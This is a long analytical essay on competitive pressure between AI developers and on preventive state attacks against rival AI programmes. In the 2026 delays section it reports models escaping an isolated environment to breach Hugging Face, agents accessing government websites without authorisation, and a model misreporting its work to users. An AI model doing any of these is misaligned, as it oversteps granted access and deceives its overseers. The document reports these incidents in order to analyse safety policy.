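OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The Washington Post reported in July that safety staff had to test the model for catastrophic risks in about a week, and that OpenAI had sent invitations to the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. One employee told the newspaper, "We basically failed at the process." A spokeswoman said OpenAI had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

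In September 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had wanted to launch the model before Google's conference, and that a later analysis found it exceeded the company's internal standard for persuasion. In its published assessment, OpenAI rated the model a medium risk for persuasion, a level at which its rules allowed release.

The evidence of shortened testing is stronger in OpenAI's case than in Bard's, but the evidence of a preventive motive is much weaker. None of these reports describes OpenAI's leaders as expecting to lose their position. Even a company far ahead of its rivals may want to draw attention away from a competitor's event, so ordinary commercial haste could explain the week of testing.

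### OpenAI's code red

Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, and it beat OpenAI's models on many benchmarks. According to The Information, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned staff in a memo that month that Google's progress could create "temporary economic headwinds". On 1 December he declared a code red of his own, told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT, and postponed work on advertising and on AI agents for shopping and health.

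OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. The Wall Street Journal reported that executives had overruled employees who wanted more time to improve it. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's consumer products, replied that the company had been working on the model for many months and that the code red was not why it came out that week.

Altman forecast a decline in a memo to staff before the decision, which makes the memo better evidence than a public statement. But he expected the trouble to be temporary, and Levy's hypotheses imply that a temporary loss gives only a weak reason to gamble. Moving engineers from advertising to ChatGPT is also a fairly safe response to a rival. The employees who objected seem to have worried about the model's quality, and there are no reports that OpenAI dropped safety tests. The case therefore shows fear and haste, but not that OpenAI knowingly took a greater risk.

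### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

The clearest example from 2026 is Anthropic's change to its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it had promised to stop training more capable models if it could not make them safe enough. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, describe the version that replaced it in February as the policy's most significant update yet. Semafor reported that the company had dropped the pledge, and quoted an executive as saying it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". In a statement quoted by Firstpost, Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

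Companies seldom say publicly that they relaxed a safety rule because of their rivals, since saying so invites criticism. That makes Anthropic's explanation more believable than most public statements of motive. The company considered keeping the pledge but chose to publish reports on its models' risks and have outsiders review them. A board member also defended the new policy for a reason unrelated to competition, saying it was more flexible than a binary trigger.

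Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had basically given up on hard commitments and would now release models whenever it found its own arguments reasonable. He still thought it more honest to withdraw the promise openly than to break it quietly later. The change made it easier for Anthropic to take risks in the future, but it was not itself a risky action, and nobody has shown that Anthropic was about to reach the point at which it would have had to pause.

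### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI kept its main safety requirements but added a condition about rivals. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous capability. A "High" model could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A "Critical" model could create unprecedented ways to cause such harm, and needs safeguards even during development.

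In its framework, OpenAI says it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall danger. OpenAI also promised to remain more protective than the other developer.

In a similar clause, in a footnote to its earlier policy, Anthropic wrote that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protections. It reasoned that its own contribution to the total risk would then be small. It promised that if it lowered the safeguards, it would acknowledge the danger and press the American government to regulate.

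The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". When the first version of the new policy appeared in February, Time reported that Anthropic had promised to match or exceed its rivals' safety efforts, and to delay development if its leaders believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The promise to delay therefore applies only when Anthropic is ahead, which is when a delay is least likely to make it fall behind.

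In February 2025, Google DeepMind presented the measures in its *Frontier Safety Framework* as recommendations for the whole industry, and wrote that its own adoption of them "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". It has since revised the framework several times, most recently in April 2026. An analysis of that revision, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls it an improvement overall but criticises its reliance on internal judgment with little accountability to outsiders.

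Under these clauses, a developer promises to be careful only as long as its rivals are. A reasonable argument for them is that withholding a dangerous capability protects few people if anyone can already get it from a careless company, and may cede the lead to that company. A conditional promise can also give rivals a reason to be careful, since they know others will respond if they aren't.

But as in Abraham and colleagues' model, a promise to show restraint only if rivals do depends on detecting cheating, and outsiders can only partly check the safeguards behind a rival's release. If OpenAI wrongly judged a rival's safeguards to be weak and relaxed its own, a third developer could cite OpenAI's decision as a reason to do the same. All of the developers could become less careful this way without any of them breaking its promise.

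The clauses also differ in how early they apply. OpenAI's applies only after a rival has released a dangerous system, so it permits a response but not a preventive act. Anthropic's footnote also covered a rival that was about to build a dangerous model, which is closer to preemption. Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge comes closest to prevention, because it did not depend on any particular rival having built such a model or being about to.

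### Delays in 2026

OpenAI has nevertheless slowed down several times without any promise from its rivals to do the same. In the summer of 2026, two models it was testing broke out of an isolated environment, gained internet access and breached another company, Hugging Face, as CBS News recounts in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. OpenAI says it then paused some training for two weeks, including some for its next model, Astra, and delayed a large training run until 28 August while it set stricter security requirements.

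OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives as a further reason that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking. The company's largest planned training run was still on hold when it published this explanation on 18 August, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. Days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported. OpenAI thus slowed down although its closest rival had said it would not.

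In late September OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) links this pause to OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation. On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, according to Reuters. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less inclined to give up on difficult tasks than earlier ones. But it fell short in staying within its authorisation and in how it reported its work to users.

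OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that the company's stricter requirements "slow the pace of model releases". According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI has also said that the September pause came at a "real competitive cost", and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. In mid-November, OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked second overall, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

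The delays are good evidence that fear of a rival does not always override caution. They are weaker evidence of how much OpenAI would sacrifice for safety, because it had other reasons to hold back. Few businesses would buy an agent that ignores the limits of its authority, and a developer whose models break into other companies can expect lawsuits. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public. The training pauses are better evidence of a willingness to sacrifice for safety than the shelved release, because customers would hardly have noticed if OpenAI had kept training.

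OpenAI also has a safety argument for moving quickly. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, repeats OpenAI president Greg Brockman's claim that there is a "defenders window", a limited time in which the best AI can help people secure important systems before powerful hacking tools spread. This is a reason to act before a relative decline, although here defenders would be losing ground to attackers. The argument may be correct, but it would also be convenient for a company that wanted to release a model early for commercial reasons.

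### Anthropic's delay and Moonshot's filter

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. When a new model advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. In October Amodei had written that Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back an earlier model, Mythos, from February to June.

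*Same Song, New Ticker*, from the critical newsletter Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the training run, that Anthropic still released the products it could sell that quarter, and that nobody outside the company checks the 14-day rule. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share sale. The newsletter concedes that something was probably delayed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

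In the same prospectus, Anthropic warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". Developers have rarely predicted in writing that they would lose ground to competitors and then accepted the loss. But companies list almost every conceivable risk in a prospectus, so the warning shows that Anthropic's lawyers had thought of this one and gives little evidence of how likely its managers considered it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi judges that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing despite a short-term disadvantage and sometimes does not.

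Moonshot, a Chinese developer, limited its model's abilities without delaying it. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for its predecessor. Moonshot was behind the leading American developers, so its choice is slight evidence against the prediction of some race models that laggards are the most reckless. But it gave up only a small part of the model's gain over its predecessor, and two weeks later it published the model's weights (the numbers that make the model work), which no developer can take back.

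### Proposals for shared limits

A developer that slows down alone may lose ground, so several developers have asked for rules that bind everyone. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits could rise as confidence in safety grew.

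The proposed measure is perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Developers measure it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text, and usually report its logarithm, called the loss. A lower loss means better predictions. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. He expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be.

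Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and on what they must achieve before crossing it. One possible condition is a better way to monitor AI systems than reading their written reasoning. He admits that publishing OpenAI's figures shows competitors where the company stands, but considers shared safety measures more urgent.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published the losses of Anthropic's models and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that a limit based on loss has serious drawbacks. The most important, he argued, is that loss does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for successful work. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from the Chinese news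 site IT之家, gives his figures for four OpenAI models, which are based on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Kaplan also thinks developers could game the measure. He thinks limiting pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning, where a model can learn to cheat if its rewards are badly designed. He would combine several checks, including benchmarks of finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and auditors who work inside the companies. He would also have developers wait before using a new model to build its successor.

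Pachocki and Kaplan disagree less than the exchange suggests. Pachocki had already written that perplexity misses gains made outside pretraining and is hard to compare between companies, and he wanted other measurements alongside it. Kaplan's table is a strong objection to a limit based on loss alone, but it doesn't settle whether developers could agree on a wider set of measures. A wider set would be harder to game, but it would also give developers more to disagree about.

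A bigger difficulty is that nobody has to comply. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date. A shared limit would also hurt the leading developer most, because rivals could catch up while it waited. Developers who expected a limit to take effect on a certain date might rush to finish their largest models before then.

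A law would address the commitment problem between the companies it covers. Lehane asks Congress for mandatory national requirements, and Amodei wants Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next. Tech Trenches objects that a company that has just sold shares worth $81 billion can afford such rules more easily than one trying to catch up. This does not make the rules wrong, but it gives the leaders a commercial reason to favour them as well as a safety one. An American law would also leave Chinese developers free to continue.

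### Resignations and other criticism

Many employees think that their companies cannot solve the problem alone. In July 2026 more than 1,200 people at leading AI developers, including some senior executives, signed a statement asking the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) summarized the industry's view: no company could risk slowing down alone. OpenAI's pause a few weeks later suggests that this was exaggerated, at least for short pauses.

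Other employees resigned. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic in September, warning that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade" and that the leading companies were doing too little about it. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, then urged safety-minded staff to leave the leading developers. His advice has a clear drawback, since the people who objected to the rushed testing of GPT-4o could do so only because they worked at OpenAI.

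In 2019, when Miles Brundage worked at OpenAI, he wrote *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* with Amanda Askell and Gillian Hadfield. They argued that AI companies might have to cooperate to stop competition from eroding safety. When he left the company in October 2024, Brundage said that no leading developer, including OpenAI, was ready for AGI. He also warned that treating AI as a zero-sum race between countries makes cutting corners on safety more likely. He has since founded an institute that campaigns for independent audits of AI developers.

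People who resign have seen more than outsiders and have usually given up money to speak. But they differ from the colleagues who stayed, and a general warning about corner-cutting does not show which test a company skipped or whether a rival was the reason. Employees' accounts of GPT-4o are more useful because they describe a specific week and a specific set of tests.

Some critics think the companies are too cautious. CBS News quotes Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissing "doomsday narratives" about AI, and David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, saying that the warnings are "becoming a panic". Other opponents of a slowdown argue that restrictions could let China overtake the United States. They are making a preventive argument on behalf of a country, and any developer that wants to go faster can use it.

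### Missing forecasts and schedules

Most of what developers expect of their rivals is still secret, but lawsuits have made some internal emails public. In May 2015, before he and Elon Musk helped to found OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote to Musk that if people were going to develop powerful AI anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". In December 2018 Musk told OpenAI's leaders that without a dramatic change in resources, it had no chance of remaining relevant compared with Google. A few months later OpenAI set up a company that could take money from investors. Because these emails were private and written before the decisions, they are better evidence of motive than anything available on the launches of GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. But they concern how OpenAI was founded and financed, not how long it should test a model.

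It is also unclear how long developers would have tested their models without rivals. The closest baseline is GPT-4. OpenAI finished training it in August 2022, before ChatGPT set off the race, and released it in March 2023 after more than six months of safety work. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. A shorter test is therefore not always worse, but a GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months.

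In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to publish how much of its research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. It also plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access to internal data. If evaluators kept dated copies of release plans and forecasts about rivals, later researchers could check whether a developer changed its testing after a competitor's launch. They would still have to estimate what the developer would have done without any competitors.

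## Whether a state would attack a rival's AI programme

An AI developer that fears a rival can only work faster, but a government can also try to stop the rival by force. As far as anyone knows, no government has attacked another country's AI programme for this reason. In March 2026, during its war with the United States, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, but there is no sign that it was trying to hold back American AI. Researchers therefore have to rely on theory, exercises and comparisons with nuclear weapons.

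The argument that a state would attack has four premises:

1. AGI would shift power sharply towards the country that built it first.
2. The loser could not recover.
3. The loser could see the shift coming early enough to act.
4. An attack would stop the shift at a bearable cost.

The leaders who decide would have to believe all four, whether or not they are true.

### How sharply AGI would shift power

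SLDinfo's *AI and International Security* (2026) argues that if AI brings gradual benefits, a country that is behind would lose more from a war than from staying somewhat behind. If the benefits are abrupt and decisive, it argues, the country has to choose between attacking soon and accepting permanent inferiority. The same distinction between slow and fast shifts in power appears in the bargaining models.

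In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks) would give its first owner a decisive military advantage only if two conditions were met. Military capability would have to grow too quickly for other states to keep up, and the new capability would have to undermine nuclear deterrence. The second condition is harder to meet, because a country that can still destroy several of its enemy's cities can still deter that enemy.

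In *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, his chapter in the Perry World House collection, Fearon argues that AGI will not provide a reliable way to destroy a well-prepared enemy's nuclear weapons or a perfect defence against them. An attacker could never test such a complicated operation under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random, cut its command systems off from outside networks or find other ways to deliver a bomb. He concludes that even a state with huge economic and conventional military advantages could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. He worries more that AGI will help small groups make biological or chemical weapons.

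The arithmetic supports him. If an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 200 warheads, independently of the others, two will survive on average, and the chance of destroying all 200 is only about 13 per cent.

Nuclear weapons do not protect a country from everything a stronger rival could do. Few people would believe a threat to start a nuclear war over lost export markets, a propaganda campaign or a refusal to sell medicines. A government could therefore expect to lose a great deal of relative power because of AGI even if it never feared an invasion. It is much less likely to risk a nuclear war to prevent those losses than to prevent an invasion.

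A country that leads in AI also has to turn that lead into power. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, points out that a country with AGI would have to find valuable tasks that AGI performs more cheaply than the alternatives. The report predicts that this will sometimes be unworkable.

### Whether the loser could recover

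Economists disagree about how long a lead in AGI would last. A RAND report describes one view, that rivals would invest and imitate until the early lead eroded, with only the speed of catching up uncertain. The competing view is that AGI differs from earlier technologies in ways that could keep the leader ahead permanently.

Reaching AGI first may also matter less than using it well. RAND (2026) describes the competition as five related races, including those to adopt AI across the economy and to turn it into military power. It adds that the value of AI will be only what remains after subtracting the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. A country that reached AGI second but handled those problems better might still overtake the leader.

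China's main difficulty in catching up would be a shortage of chips. American developers have far more chips than Chinese developers, and American export controls limit how many China can buy. Even so, the research group Epoch AI estimates that the most capable American models are only months ahead of China's, which suggests that the shortage has so far slowed China less than one might expect.

The shortage could hurt China more if AI systems take over AI research, since the country with more chips could then run more AI researchers. Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that China might be able to steal American models but still lack the computing power to compete. The second premise therefore depends heavily on whether AI speeds up its own development.

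### Whether anyone could see it coming

Other states can detect a nuclear test, but no comparable event would reveal that a rival had built AGI. Satellites can photograph a data centre without showing what runs inside it. SLDinfo complains that governments have no established measures of national AI capacity like those they use for nuclear stockpiles. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung, warns that two states could go to war, each expecting to win, because AI is harder to count than planes or missiles.

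Delaney points out that if AI improves too quickly, the rival may notice too late, and if it improves too slowly, the leader may never get far enough ahead to be worth attacking. The argument therefore works best if the decisive period lasts between several months and a few years. Even then, the leader could add computing power in small steps, so that no single step seems worth a war.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps" and to arrive in some fields long before others. Scientists would still have to check its discoveries, and factories would have to make the products. If he is right, no country will suddenly become dominant, and the first and third premises both fail.

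It is unclear whether poor information would make an attack more or less likely. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* argues that leaders might fear the worst, or might hesitate to take a great risk over a danger they cannot measure. Sarah Kreps argues that a faster race could be safer, because the main danger is a long period in which each rival is unsure what the other has. Miles Brundage replies in the same collection that speed is itself dangerous because it makes developers cut corners. Kreps's argument also holds only if the race is fairly open, but a government that expects an attack has good reason to keep its progress secret.

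### Whether an attack would work

Delaney lists the options in order of severity, using China as the attacker. The mildest are cyberattacks on data centres and covert sabotage, such as hiring criminals to cut cables. Assassinations of researchers and missile strikes come next. The most extreme is a nuclear explosion high above the United States, which would damage electronics across much of the continent. He thinks each step is much less likely than the one before.

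Data centres are expensive and easy to find, but their owners are adding new ones quickly. Suppose a country's computing capacity doubles every year and an attack destroys 90 per cent of it. If new chips keep arriving on schedule, the country would regain its old capacity in about 11 months. Its government could shorten the delay by giving the surviving chips to the leading developer.

Destroying the chip factories would cause a longer delay, because only a few plants can make the most advanced chips. But an attack works best before the rival has installed the chips it needs, and they may already be in place by the time there is strong evidence that AGI is coming. Nuclear programmes present a similar problem, although a state that bombs an unfinished reactor knows what the reactor could produce.

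The target would also still have its nuclear weapons. Even if AGI could eventually overcome nuclear deterrence, the attack would have to come before then. Katzke and Futerman answer that an adversary might expect to keep a limited attack from growing into a general war, whether it used cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear ones. This is plausible for cyberattacks, which rivals already carry out against each other, but much less so for dozens of missile strikes on the American or Chinese mainland. Past attacks on nuclear programmes were mostly against states that could do little to retaliate.

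A simple calculation shows how the premises combine. Suppose a country's leaders think domination by a rival with AGI would be as bad as a ruinous war. An attack has a 20 per cent chance of causing such a war. If it does not cause one, it has a 50 per cent chance of stopping the rival's programme for good, and otherwise changes nothing. Let p be the chance that the rival will dominate the country if its leaders wait.

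- Waiting carries a risk of p.
- Attacking carries a risk of 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.5 × p), or 0.2 + 0.4p.
- Attacking is the safer choice if p is more than one-third.

The estimate of p combines several beliefs. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) names three that an adversary of the United States might doubt: that AI can give anyone a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States is on course to get one, and that it would use one to threaten the adversary's survival. Moderate doubt about each can be enough to make the leaders wait, because p is the product of the three probabilities. If they give each a 50 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, p is about 13 per cent and they wait. If they give each 80 per cent, p is about 51 per cent and they attack.

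The calculation assumes, in the attacker's favour, that one attack could stop a programme for good. It also leaves out the possibility that a surviving programme would become more secret and more military, as Iraq's nuclear programme did after 1981.

### Burdette and Demelash's estimate

The most detailed study of the question is by Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. RAND later published a final version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Passages that Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes from it name four variables that affect a leader's decision:

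- what kind of shift in the balance of power the leader expects
- how effective the different ways of preventing it would be
- what each of them would cost
- whether the leader thinks conflict with the rival is inevitable, which includes the rival making excessive demands once it is stronger

The danger of an attack is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, particularly if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, warns that advisers who convince leaders that AGI will transform the world may also make them more willing to attack.

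Burdette and Demelash apply their variables to three scenarios and conclude that war is unlikely. They find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The final version keeps both conclusions but changes "preventive war" to "preventive attacks" in the second. The new wording covers sabotage and limited strikes, which are easier to imagine between nuclear powers than a deliberate war.

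A country with a monopoly on AGI is plausibly more likely to attack a rival's programme than a country trying to prevent a monopoly. It would know from experience what AGI can do and would be attacking a weaker rival, while the other country would have to attack a stronger rival on the basis of a forecast. Schub's finding that dominant states are more likely to use force against a nuclear programme is consistent with this. However, the United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons for four years and did not attack the Soviet Union, and a government confident of its lead in AI might see no need to hurry either.

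The estimate that war is unlikely is reasonable, because an attack requires leaders to hold several uncertain beliefs at once and to accept a risk of nuclear war. But it is a judgement, since there are no past cases from which to calculate a rate.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang are much more confident that states would act. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they argue that a great power will sabotage any rival that tries to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, and that fear of sabotage will stop anyone from trying. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. According to Delaney, they think MAIM is already the default and that governments should make it more stable.

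There is little evidence that the threat of attack already deters states from seeking dominance in AI. American companies are openly building enormous data centres, and the American government says it wants to win the AI race. If that is a bid for dominance, nobody has deterred it. *Against racing to AGI* argues that no race to AGI had begun by mid-2025. If that is right, there was nothing yet to deter.

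Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, criticised the proposal soon after it appeared. Mazarr's later essay restates their main objections. Neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war, and no obvious threshold would tell a government when to attack. A country might also hurry to reach superintelligence before anyone could stop it, because superintelligence would let it defend itself. The three critics feared that the two sides would watch each other with growing paranoia until one of them attacked by mistake.

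Mazarr also thinks MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. In the Cold War, neither side could gain from striking first because the other could always retaliate. Under MAIM, each side has to be ready to strike first. The objection is serious because a government can easily tell if it has launched a nuclear attack, but its AI companies' ordinary business might look to a rival like a bid for dominance.

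Delaney defends part of the idea. Russia does not know exactly what one of its jets would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, and he thinks this uncertainty makes Russia more careful. An attacker could also start with cyberattacks and small acts of sabotage, which would show where its limits were and leave time to negotiate.

He then estimates three probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

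| Step | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | 70% |
| China delays American AI by at least six months through attacks | 60% |
| The United States backs down to avoid a world war | 60% |
| All three | about 25% |

Delaney's first two steps have a combined probability of 42 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with Burdette and Demelash's conclusion that war is unlikely. Part of the difference is that Delaney counts cyberattacks and sabotage. But his second estimate still looks high, because cyberattacks are the most likely method and it would take an unusually successful series of them to delay a whole country's AI industry by six months.

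Some attacks that MAIM covers would not come from a preventive motive. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also expect states to stop a rival that might lose control of its AI. A government that feared that such an accident could destroy both countries might attack even a rival whose intentions it trusted.

Katzke and Futerman make similar assumptions but conclude that countries would do better to agree not to race. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage, they argue, the reasons for racing are also reasons for a rival to attack a country that tries to build it alone. That country could avoid the danger only if it could hide the project, or if its rivals did not understand what was at stake or thought they could win the race themselves.

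Katzke and Futerman say that states deciding whether to race for superintelligence face a trust dilemma. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, each side prefers mutual restraint and races only because it expects the other to. Inspections could therefore be enough to prevent a race, and Katzke and Futerman think they would work because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI.

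Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the Perry World House collection, disagree. They think civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would have to see a country's economic and military secrets. Their view describes today's industry better, because the most capable models are commercial products. They propose that leading states and companies agree on standards, such as special hardware or watermarks, that distinguish military systems from civilian ones. These standards might make military AI easier to monitor, but they would not limit the civilian models that could lead to superintelligence.

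### What leaders believe

Karl Mueller, a critic of MAIM, argues that peace will depend on what leaders believe about AGI, whether or not they are right. Even if Fearon is correct that AGI cannot disarm a nuclear power, a government might attack because it thinks a rival is about to gain that ability. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that the same fear could make states quicker to use force in a crisis that began over something else. It also suggests that weaker states might, as they fall behind, let computers decide when to launch nuclear weapons, with the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent.

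RAND exercises provide some evidence that belief in a first-mover advantage affects decisions. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report that participants who thought AGI would reward the first country to build it recommended a more aggressive American response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. But the participants were not randomly assigned their beliefs, and people who favour aggressive policies may be more inclined to believe in a first-mover advantage. Advice given in an exercise also carries no risk of war.

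American leaders often talk as if the first two premises were true. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended pursuing AGI through a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. President Trump has said that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Katzke and Futerman also quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Chinese officials could take such statements as evidence of what the United States would do with a decisive lead, or dismiss them as the usual language of politicians and companies seeking money.

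In early 2026, Mazarr found little sign that either the American or the Chinese government expected a sudden defeat. American officials assumed they were ahead and could stay there. Most reports on Chinese experts' views said the experts saw a gradual competition in which using AI widely mattered as much as having the best model. In August, CNAS agreed that AGI was not the guiding aim in China that it is in Silicon Valley, but said it was becoming a higher priority for Beijing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, published in October, also found that China did not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence. It recommends that the United States avoid provoking a race that does not yet fully exist.

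These descriptions of Chinese views come mostly from outsiders reading public sources. If Chinese leaders were seriously considering sabotage, they would have strong reason to hide it. The descriptions are evidence against a strong preventive motive today, but those views could change quickly after a breakthrough.

### The CNAS report and the Chinese reply

In the CNAS report, the former White House official Jacob Stokes considers what the United States might do if China seemed likely to reach AGI first. He recommends an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene. He also discusses military strikes on Chinese data centres, including strikes before China has AGI, and acknowledges that these could lead to a general war.

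The report lists strikes as one option, but it also advises the United States to keep its technology from helping Chinese AI, to talk to China about AGI, and to prepare to copy or steal AGI if China gets it first. If stealing works, the country that loses the race can catch up, so it has much less reason to attack. Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up further talks.

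China's state-run Global Times called talk of using force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". It noted that one of the think tank's founders, Kurt Campbell, later worked in the White House, and warned that the idea of strikes could likewise move from the think tank into official policy. It also warned that the global digital order could be at risk if any country could label another's supercomputers or power grids a strategic threat.

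Neither text is good evidence that an attack is likely. Stokes was not writing for the government, and governments plan for many things they never do, as the American studies of China's nuclear programme in the 1960s show. A newspaper controlled by the Chinese Communist Party also has reason to make American intentions look as threatening as possible. But the exchange illustrates Mueller's concern, because people in Beijing can see an American proposal to study an option as preparation for an attack.

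### Chip controls and Taiwan

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, although it has changed the rules several times. Like the 1941 oil embargo on Japan, the restrictions weaken a rival that can still fight. But chips, unlike oil, are not used up, and China is making more of its own, so the restrictions do not set a deadline as Japan's shrinking oil reserve did.

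The controls could still strengthen China's preventive motive by making it harder for China to catch up. Lifting them would reduce that danger but help China build AGI sooner, which might give the United States a preventive motive.

Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, including Nvidia's. A war or blockade that stopped production there would badly slow American AI developers. It would also hurt Chinese developers, who still use many Nvidia chips, but they have less to lose because export controls already limit their supply. China could therefore gain ground on the United States in AI even if the war set both countries back.

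If China attacked Taiwan, it would be hard to show that AI was the reason. The Chinese government has claimed the island since 1949 and might invade for reasons unrelated to AI. Fear of falling behind in AI could affect the timing, as the oil embargo affected the timing of Japan's attack, but historians would need internal records to tell.

### Ways to weaken the motive

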